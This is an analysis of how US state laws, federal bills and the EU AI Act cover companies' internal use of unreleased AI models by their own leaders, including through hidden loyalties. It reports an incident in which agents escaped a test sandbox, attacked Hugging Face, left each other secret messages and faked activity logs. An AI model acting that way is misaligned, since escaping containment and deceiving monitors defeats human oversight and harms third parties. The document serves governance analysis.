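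This rule is more useful against a cover-up. Suppose a company announces that it checks all internal use for signs of cyberattacks, but its chief executive has had his own account exempted. The announcement would probably be misleading about how the company manages catastrophic risk, even if he used the account only for attacks that he supervised closely and that therefore fall outside the definition. But the rule does not require the company to announce how it monitors internal use, and a company that says less about it makes fewer statements that could be shown to be false.

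Incident reports would help little in the hacking case. If the chief executive approves each step, the company probably need not report the attacks. If he leaves the model unsupervised, the company must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the first person to know about it would be the chief executive, who ordered it.

The reporting duty fits the hidden loyalty case somewhat better. A model's deception of its own developer can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, as long as the model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring and the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that hid its loyalty from the company's testers might qualify, but someone other than the executive would first have to find out. The act also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, so the company might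 find a hidden loyalty by testing for one and have no duty to report it.

### Could a company bind its own leaders?

A company could write limits on its leaders into its framework. For example, it could promise to log executives' use of unreleased models as it logs everyone else's, and to let a reviewer who answers to independent directors read the logs. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework and penalises it for failing to, so a voluntary promise could become a legal duty.

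SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A company that broke a promise not to use its models to influence elections could therefore argue that the promise was never legally part of its framework, even though it appeared in the same document. The penalty provision helps the state because it doesn't distinguish between the promises in a framework. But a court would probably take the company's argument seriously, since the whole chapter is about catastrophic risk.

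Whether a rule is enforceable would depend largely on its wording. A rule that the company logs every executive's use of its models helps manage catastrophic risk, because some things an executive could do with a model, such as starting an unsupervised attack, meet the definition of that risk. The rule would still serve that purpose if it also exposed a lawful political campaign. Rules about access, logging and approval therefore have a good chance of being enforceable, much better than rules about what leaders may try to achieve. Access rules could be useful in all four cases, as long as they also cover training runs and somebody independent reads the logs.

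The leaders could still change the rules. When a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It doesn't need permission or have to give advance notice. A chief executive could abolish the logging rule on Monday, use the model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. Publication would at least alert employees and officials to the change, so such a promise would do more to warn them than to restrain the leaders.

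A safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger limits. KQED cites the index in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

A dispute in February 2026 shows how much room a company has to interpret its own framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that risk level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work on its own for long periods. It said this model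 could not, though it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

So OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. If a promise about leaders' use of models were equally vague, the leaders would be the first to interpret it.

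The safeguards in dispute would not have restrained leaders anyway. Fortune (2026) describes the related protections for "large-scale internal deployment" as a way to catch a model that acts deceptively, hides its abilities or works against its developers' intentions. A model that faithfully serves the chief executive does none of these things to him. Like "extensively" in the act, "large-scale" also may not cover a powerful model with only a few users.

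Thresholds can restrict internal use when leaders are willing to apply them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, in August after the model reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The company said that such precautions had caused great cost and delay. A leader seeking power would have the same commercial reasons as any other leader to avoid these precautions, and would also have a personal reason, since they could limit the use of models to gain power.

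### Penalties

A large developer that violates its framework, makes a forbidden statement, or fails to provide a required document or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million.

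A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and one fifteen-hundredth of the loss in the hacking case. The act does not explain what counts as a single violation, so the total might grow if a court counted each unlogged session or each misleading statement separately. In any event, the company pays, and the act provides no penalty for an executive personally. It also does not let officials suspend an executive's access to a model.

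A lawsuit could hurt a developer more than the fine, since the Attorney General could demand internal documents and the publicity might frighten investors. This would worry leaders who depend on outside money more than a controlling owner whose company was already earning billions from a model nobody else had.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The biggest test of SB 53 so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, including one it had not released, broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED reports that OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were apparently trying to steal the answers to the test.

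Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board some of them had set up, and that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

This was an autonomous cyberattack by internal models, the kind of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk describes, but OpenAI did not have to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a state assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of a billion-dollar loss.

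According to KQED, another reason is that the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to the part of the incident definition about models that deceive their developers, and only if the evaluation was designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which comes close to deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. OES could perhaps have treated this as an incident if it also believed the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

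The state did not require a report when hundreds of agents attacked another company on their own. A chief executive who directed a similar attack would be even less likely to have to report it. The victim might notice, as Hugging Face did, but would then have to work out who was responsible. OpenAI eventually connected the attack to its agents and disclosed this, but an executive who had directed an attack would try to prevent such a disclosure.

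OpenAI chose to let researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and handled the problem. These limits would matter a great deal if leaders were under suspicion, because the researchers could study what the models did but not whether the people in charge had acted properly.

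Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, later asked California to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to require that models be monitored for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation. This could produce useful records of what internal models do, but it would do less to constrain the company's leaders if its own managers ran the monitoring and decided which alerts mattered.

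### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

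Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies are part of its framework, the alleged failures could also violate SB 53, and unfair competition law generally allows the state to sue over business practices that break other laws. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Those remedies go beyond the penalties in SB 53.

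These older laws could reach leaders better than SB 53, because they do not depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that publicly promised to control its executives' use of models but secretly exempted those executives might be liable for deceiving its customers. The market case would still be difficult, since a company that keeps its best model to itself and says nothing about it may not have deceived anyone.

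The investigation also shows how hard it is to get information from a developer. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet ruled. But Bonta had trouble getting records even though he knew which company to investigate and what had happened. An official would not know either of those things if a few executives were secretly using an unreleased model.

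California has more influence over OpenAI than over most developers because a charity controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Attorney General Bonta obtained concessions intended to protect its charitable assets and prioritize safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He could not use his powers over charities against an ordinary company with a controlling owner.

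### How California could tighten the duties

Some of SB 53's weaknesses depend on how officials apply it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the act as a way to gather evidence for later laws. On this view, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks must be. If officials insisted on more detail, a framework might have to state who can approve a training run, whose use the company logs and who can grant exemptions. Leaders would then find it harder to claim that they had authorised themselves.

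Verification is the less developed half of this approach. *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. ARI's criticism is harsher, but both agree that the state cannot yet check much of what companies tell it.

More detailed frameworks would still deal only with catastrophic risk. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and to recommend changes to them by January 2027 and every year after that. Those definitions determine which companies the act covers, but the department has no duty to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

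## Internal use under the New York and Illinois statutes and in federal law

New York and Illinois have largely copied SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, so a model that obeys its developer's leaders mostly falls outside these two states' laws too. None of the four invented cases meets the definition in one state and fails it in another. The laws differ mainly in how much officials and outsiders can find out. New York will register developers and can add reporting duties by regulation, while Illinois will require annual independent audits. Congress has passed no comparable law. One bill would let the federal government demand information about a company's unreleased models, and another would probably count some closely supervised hacking as a catastrophic risk.

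| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Express power to add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

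### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the original text with one close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's assumption that a dangerous model is one outside human control, including the condition that no human meaningfully oversees a cyberattack. A New York court would not have to give much weight to the California legislature's removal of assisted cyberattacks, because that was a change to another state's bill. But the wording is the same, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's instruction to construe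 the law liberally. The RAISE Act therefore probably doesn't cover the hacking case either when the chief executive approves each step.

New York requires the framework to cover the same ten subjects as in California, with the same clauses on internal use. The developer must describe "in detail" how it handles these subjects, and it can face a penalty for publishing a framework that does not comply. A framework that never explained who can approve a training run would be easier to challenge in New York than in California.

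Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's duty to submit summaries of internal-use assessments as matching California's. New York's version differs in two useful ways. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a schedule other than every three months. The regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, can also share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. An unusual summary could therefore reach an official with the power to sue, although the company still decides what it assesses.

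The office's rulemaking power could matter more. It can issue regulations to implement the act, so it could define "extensively", which California's OES cannot easily do. It can also consider new reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". For example, it might ask each developer how many people can use its unreleased models and who can exempt an account from logging. The answers would be useful in all four cases because they would not depend on what the leaders were trying to achieve. A developer could object that such questions go beyond catastrophic risk, but the office could reply, as with logging rules in California, that an exempt account might also be the source of an unsupervised attack.

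Registration partly solves the problem of a company that builds a frontier model purely for its own use. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, offices and contacts, but does not list its models. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company must name only those who own at least 50%. A founder who controls a publicly traded company through special voting shares may own much less than half of it, and it is unclear whether the statement would have to name him. It would not have to name a chief executive or director without a large stake. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, in addition to any other penalty under the act. That daily amount would have little effect on the company in the market case.

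The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident begins when the company determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. In the version of the hacking case where the chief executive leaves the model unsupervised, the 72 hours might begin when an engineer finds the attack in the logs. The company would then have three days to tell the state, compared with 15 in California. The shorter deadline gives the chief executive less time to arrange a cover-up, but it does not help if he is the only person who knows about the attack.

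The act also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This limit matters little for a product sold nationwide, but it could matter for an internal model, because the company's leaders can choose where to keep it and who uses it. The act does not specify whether a model operates where its servers are, where its user sits or where its actions have effects. If a company trained and ran its model in Texas and used it to trade on New York exchanges, it could argue that the model never operated in New York, though even one user in a Manhattan office would considerably weaken that argument.

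Under the definition, all four cases have the same result as in California. In the hidden loyalty case, New York has jurisdiction if the company sells the model to an agency there, but the same doubts remain about whether the model is evading its user's control and whether enough harm could follow. If harm did occur, the act would let the company argue that another person, such as its chief executive, was responsible. Like SB 53, however, the act has no penalty for him personally.

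### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as overseeing developers through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a fair argument about technical standards, which may be out of date within a year, but it is less persuasive about rules for a developer's leaders. A rule that every use of a model must leave a record would not become outdated when the models improved.

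Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same clauses on internal use. Incident reports go to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, so one office can still catch a report that the other overlooks. Registration begins on 1 January 2027, with the same ownership thresholds as New York's. The framework and audit duties begin a year later.

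From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's main section. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether the developer did what it promised. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

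The audit report must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance. This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to having an outsider examine who holds power inside a developer. An auditor could report, for instance, that the head of safety cannot see the chief executive's logs or overrule his exemptions. The act doesn't require the company to fix this, but the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so employees, investors and officials could read at least part of it.

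Audits would make a developer's voluntary promises about its leaders more valuable. In the hidden loyalty case, if the framework required the security team to approve every change to an unreleased model's weights, an auditor who compared the training records with the approvals might find a run that nobody had approved. In the hacking case, an auditor might notice that a promised log of executives' use omitted the chief executive's account. Both schemes are therefore more likely to be discovered under Illinois law than under California law, even where the attacks fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

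That chance depends on the company having made the promise. If its framework does not mention executives' use, the auditor has no standard to check their conduct against. The developer in the market and influence cases would probably pass an audit, and its leaders could then cite the clean report as evidence that they use their models responsibly. The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Even an excellent auditor checks compliance only once a year, and a hacking campaign could be over in a week.

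Officials may see less than the auditor does. They can ask for the report, but the company can redact trade secrets and anything else it considers necessary to redact for security. The act exempts unredacted reports in officials' hands from freedom of information requests, which suggests lawmakers expected officials to obtain some. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years". Because deployment means giving a model to a third party, it is unclear how long this period lasts for a developer that never releases anything.

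The text the Illinois Senate passed sets the same maximum penalties as New York's statute and makes failing to have an audit a violation in itself. A leader with something to hide might still prefer a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, to an audit. But skipping the audit would attract attention because the company would have no report to publish.

### A federal bill that separates disclosure from release

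Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations for the likelihood of various harms. Unlike the state laws, it has no revenue threshold, so it could apply to a developer that has not yet earned anything from its models.

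The bill's best-known provision would ban companies from deploying a system unless they take part in the testing programme. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". The ban would therefore not apply to a model that a company kept in-house, as in the market case.

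A separate, broader duty would require every covered developer to join the programme and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy the information needed to carry it out, which could include code, training data and model weights. The duty would apply whether or not the developer had deployed its model. Breaking it would carry its own fine of at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million over a year, much more than the penalty for a single violation of any of the state laws.

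A company could object that its internal model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", as the definition of a covered developer requires. The objection would be weak in the market case, where the company uses the model to trade and compete across the country, but it might be stronger for a model used only in research. However, under the bill a company can become a covered developer by taking steps to start a training run, which suggests that the sponsors wanted coverage to begin well before release.

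The information duty would help most in detecting a hidden loyalty. Government testers who had the weights and training data could look for one before the company sold the model, and would have some of the access that Forethought warns outside auditors may lack. The duty would help less with the other cases, because the materials listed in the bill describe a system and how the company built it, but do not include records of who used it or for what. The Secretary would have to argue that such records were necessary for a testing programme, and would also need to know which models to ask about, because the bill does not clearly require a company to announce a new one.

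The programme would test for a broader range of harms than the state laws cover. An "adverse AI incident" requires no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and it can involve a model that follows instructions. The definition includes a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The market case could qualify as an erosion of competition, unless the word "and" means that all three must be eroded. The influence case might qualify as an erosion of civil liberties. A model with a hidden loyalty would fit the bill's definition of scheming, which includes a model hiding its objectives from its operators. Supervised hacking fits least well, but it might count if the targets included critical infrastructure, or if a chief executive who hacked federal officials were an "adversary" of the government.

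These definitions would guide the government's tests and its advice to Congress, but companies would have no duty to prevent or report such incidents. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the bill would give the government situational awareness. That would be the bill's main benefit for internal models.

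Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents hacked public websites. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled there would be no action before the election, and that President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Congress has not passed the bill.

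### What federal preemption would remove

As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts (overrides) the three states' frontier AI laws. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later more of them were doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since his warning. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This is broadly right under constitutional law, because a president cannot repeal a state statute by order, and an agency can override one only with authority from Congress.

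Congress could act, and several proposals have combined new federal duties with preemption of state laws. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

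Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The state laws are fairly uniform on internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate the same models in all of them. Federal preemption would remove the duties to publish and follow a framework, report incidents and submit summaries of internal-use assessments. It would also remove New York's register and rule-making power, and could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Little would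 be lost in the market and influence cases, where these laws barely apply. More would be lost where a company had promised to monitor its leaders, because state law makes such a promise enforceable.

A federal law that replaced the state statutes could be better or worse. The July version of Obernolte's bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the states' three-part definition of catastrophic risk but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the weapons clause, which does not require the model to act alone. If a chief executive had a model write new hacking tools, and a single attack with them could cause more than $1 billion in losses, the risk would probably count even if he approved every step. Of these laws and bills, only this one has a definition that would probably cover the supervised hacking case. However, the bill does not define a cyber weapon, and the executive could argue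 that ordinary break-ins don't involve one.

The FRONTIER Act would also require a framework to cover any decision to use a model internally, even if the model would not be used "extensively", so limiting a model to a few executives would not avoid the review. It would count any unauthorised change to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. That would help in the hidden loyalty case if the executive had bypassed the company's approval rules. But the bill omits the states' separate requirement that a company describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

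Even without preemption, federal law could replace some state duties. New York can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would let a developer comply with its whole act by following a designated federal law, if that law also required independent audits.

The wording of any preemption clause would determine whether older state laws still applied. A clause limited to laws that specifically regulate AI might not affect California's suit against OpenAI, because the suit relies on more general laws. A clause covering any state action over the development of frontier models could end the suit.

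## When an unreleased model comes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models once a company places them on the EU market. Unlike California's SB 53, the act doesn't explicitly mention internal use, so it is uncertain whether it covers a model that its developer uses only internally.

A model that its developer plans to release will come under the act, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, thinks some duties already apply during development. For a model that is only ever used in-house, the argument that the act applies rests mainly on a recital, one of the numbered explanations that come before the articles of an EU law. That argument is fairly strong if staff in Europe use the model, but weak if a few leaders use it only in California, unless their use affects people or customers in the EU.

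The question matters most for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable models, because their providers must assess and mitigate large-scale risks. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, so the presumption would apply to the models in all four cases.

### Models, systems and the EU market

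The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components, such as a user interface. A chatbot is a system, and so is a coding agent that a company's engineers use in-house.

Under Article 2, the act applies to any company in the world that places a general-purpose model or an AI system on the market in the Union, or puts an AI system into service there.

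Under Article 3, a company places a model or system on the market when it first supplies it, as part of a commercial activity, for distribution or use on the Union market, even if nobody pays. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to somebody else or "for own use in the Union". In-house use can therefore bring a system under the act. But Article 2 mentions putting into service only for systems, so the simplest reading is that in-house use does not bring the model itself under the act.

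An early version of the European Commission's *General FAQ*, from 2024, explains that the act's rules for systems depend on how people use a system, while its rules for models apply whatever the use. The rules for models include the duty to assess systemic risk. If the act covered only a company's in-house trading system, and not the model inside it, the company might have very few duties.

### A model that the company means to release

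Two provisions of the EU AI Act appear to leave a developer without duties under the Act until it launches a model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The European Commission nevertheless said in 2024 that many of the duties concern the development of models intended for release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they usually know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. They must also assess risks that may arise from developing a model, which would make little sense if the duty began only at release.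 The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, expects to start talking to developers early in the process.

According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the Commission also considers a model's life to begin with the first large pre-training run, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Commission treats it as the same model throughout its development, sale and use, unless another company significantly modifies it.

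On this view, the act appears to cover some versions of a model that a company keeps for itself. Suppose a developer sells a model in Europe and its staff use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the public version's refusals. If both come from the same pre-training run, they are apparently the same model, and that model is already on the market. An executive who used the helpful-only version to gain power would then be using a model that the act covers, even though customers can't get that version. A model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is harder to classify. Its status may depend on whether it had its own pre-training run.

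The Commission's approach to models in development depends on whether the company intends to release them, which its leaders decide. Article 3(3) defines the provider of a model as someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. Leaders who had not decided whether to release a model could argue that their company was not yet its provider. If they never released it, the Commission would probably need internal records to show that they had once intended to.

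If the leaders in the market case plan to sell their model in the EU after the year of trading, the model is already intended for release during that year, and the Commission could expect to hear about it then. If they plan to keep the model to themselves permanently, or to sell it everywhere except the EU, the Commission has to rely on other arguments for applying the Act.

### Why the research exclusions would not protect leaders

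Using a model to trade, hack or run a political campaign is not research, development or prototyping, so Articles 2(8) and 3(63) would not exclude it. A company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" them and put them into service.

Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, revised in May 2026, is the most detailed analysis of these provisions. He reads this exemption narrowly. The word "sole" rules out a model that a company uses for several purposes, and "specifically" suggests the company must have built the model for science from the start. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used in research remain under the act, and it contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products.

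The act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo looks at the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up a factory process. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be scientific research, and finding ways to use computer chips more efficiently in training would be product research. Pistillo acknowledges limits to the analogy. Scientific research can be very large, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery in basic research may soon be used in a product.

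This distinction matters if a company's leaders use an unreleased model mainly to automate AI research and pull further ahead of competitors. The exemption probably doesn't apply if that work improves the company's later products, even if the leaders call it science. The case is harder if an executive secretly uses a research model for trading, because the exemption refers to the purpose for which the company developed the model and put it into service. The company could argue that one person's secret use did not change that purpose, and the Commission could reply that the executive had put the model into service for a different one.

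Even if no exclusion applies, the Commission has to show that the company placed the model on the market or put a system into service.

### A model that the company never releases

The argument that the Act covers a model kept in-house depends on recital 97. Under the recital, the duties for models generally apply once a company places a model on the market, but a model also "should be considered to be placed on the market" when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. Putting into service includes a company's own use in the Union, so the recital closes much of the gap that Article 2 leaves. A developer that built its unreleased model into a coding agent for engineers in Dublin would have placed the model on the market, even if no customer saw it.

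The recital then exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes", under two conditions. The processes must not be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and the use must not affect the rights of natural persons (people, not companies). A model that only helped staff find documents might meet both conditions, but one that screened job applicants would probably fail the second.

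Finally, the recital provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. In 2024 the European Commission read this as a third condition of the exemption, which a model with systemic risk could never meet. On that reading, if a developer put a system containing a frontier model into service in its European office, the act would cover the model even if the system did only harmless work.

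The Commission's reading of "always" is more natural than a broader or narrower one. The broadest reading would cover every model with systemic risk anywhere in the world, which is hard to accept because Article 2 limits the act to activities with some connection to the EU. A developer might prefer a narrower reading, in which the sentence only describes what happens once a model is on the market. But the sentence comes directly after an exemption for internal use and seems to limit it, and on the narrower reading it would have little effect.

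The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give examples of placing a model on the market. According to Freshfields' summary, most involve customers downloading the model, reaching it through a cloud service or using it in an app. But the examples also include a model that a company uses for internal processes, if these are essential to something it provides to third parties or if they affect people's rights in the Union.

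This example could cover more than the rule about a company's own systems, because it is about the effects of the use and does not expressly require anyone to operate the model in Europe. A company could run its model entirely in California and still place it on the EU market if the model was essential to a service it sold to Europeans.

Many unreleased models might meet that description. Anthropic, for example, uses Model 2 for coding and sells its products in the EU. The Commission could argue that this work is essential to those products. Anthropic could reply that it sold AI models before it had Model 2, so the model is useful but not essential. The answer would probably change as companies handed more of their development work to AI.

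The current version of the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the example about internal processes but omits the earlier statement that models with systemic risk can never be exempt. This omission is weak evidence that the Commission has changed its mind, because a summary can leave things out and the recital has not changed.

### Arguments on both sides

Pistillo thinks recital 97 is the most persuasive basis for covering a model that stays in-house. To write software or run experiments for a company, a model needs tools, computing power and permission to act, and once it has these it is part of a system. Most serious internal use therefore involves a system, and the recital covers the model inside it. All four cases involve such a system, since a model cannot trade or break into computers without access to other machines.

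Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that a provider places a model on the market just by making it available for use in its own business. Other EU law gives this some support. The regulation on products linked to deforestation, for example, counts a trader's use of goods in its own business as commercial activity. But few people would say that a company had put something on the market by using it in its own office. Pistillo has doubts about this argument too, partly because it would remove almost all the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

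Another argument is that if in-house use brought systems under the act but never general-purpose models, the act could cover an internal system built on a narrow, weaker model but not the models most likely to cause large-scale harm. Lawmakers seem unlikely to have wanted this, though Pistillo mentions that the act generally treats providers of general-purpose models more lightly than providers of systems, which might explain it.

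The best objection is that recitals do not bind the way articles do. The EU's Court of Justice uses them to interpret unclear provisions, but a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo himself relies on this rule to reject a wide research exemption that another recital seems to offer. A developer could use the same rule against recital 97, arguing that lawmakers included "putting into service" in Article 2 for systems but not for models, and that a recital cannot add it.

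The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 3 covers supplying a model for "use on the Union market", and that those words do not clearly require a customer, so the recital can help to explain them without contradicting them. This argument works well for a model that hundreds of employees in Europe use to build products, but less well for one that only a chief executive can use, because it is odd to say that he supplies the model to himself on a market.

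The European Commission's guidelines are not binding either, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, so a cautious company would follow them. A company whose leaders were hiding their use of a model might risk a fine and argue about the law only if the Commission found out.

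### What counts as happening in the EU

SB 53 covers a company's use of its models wherever its staff or victims are, but whether the AI Act covers a leader's use of an unreleased model can depend on location.

Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union" and "on the Union market". The clearest case for applying the Act is a company that gives staff in its European offices access to an internal system. The leading American developers have such offices, so a model widely used by their staff is probably used in the EU too. Leaders could avoid this by limiting access to a few people at headquarters, which would make the Act, like SB 53, less likely to apply.

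Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU, meaning people or organisations there that use an AI system under their own authority. It could apply to a developer's European subsidiary that used an internal system, even if the parent company built it in California.

Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an internal research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe, who use them in their work.

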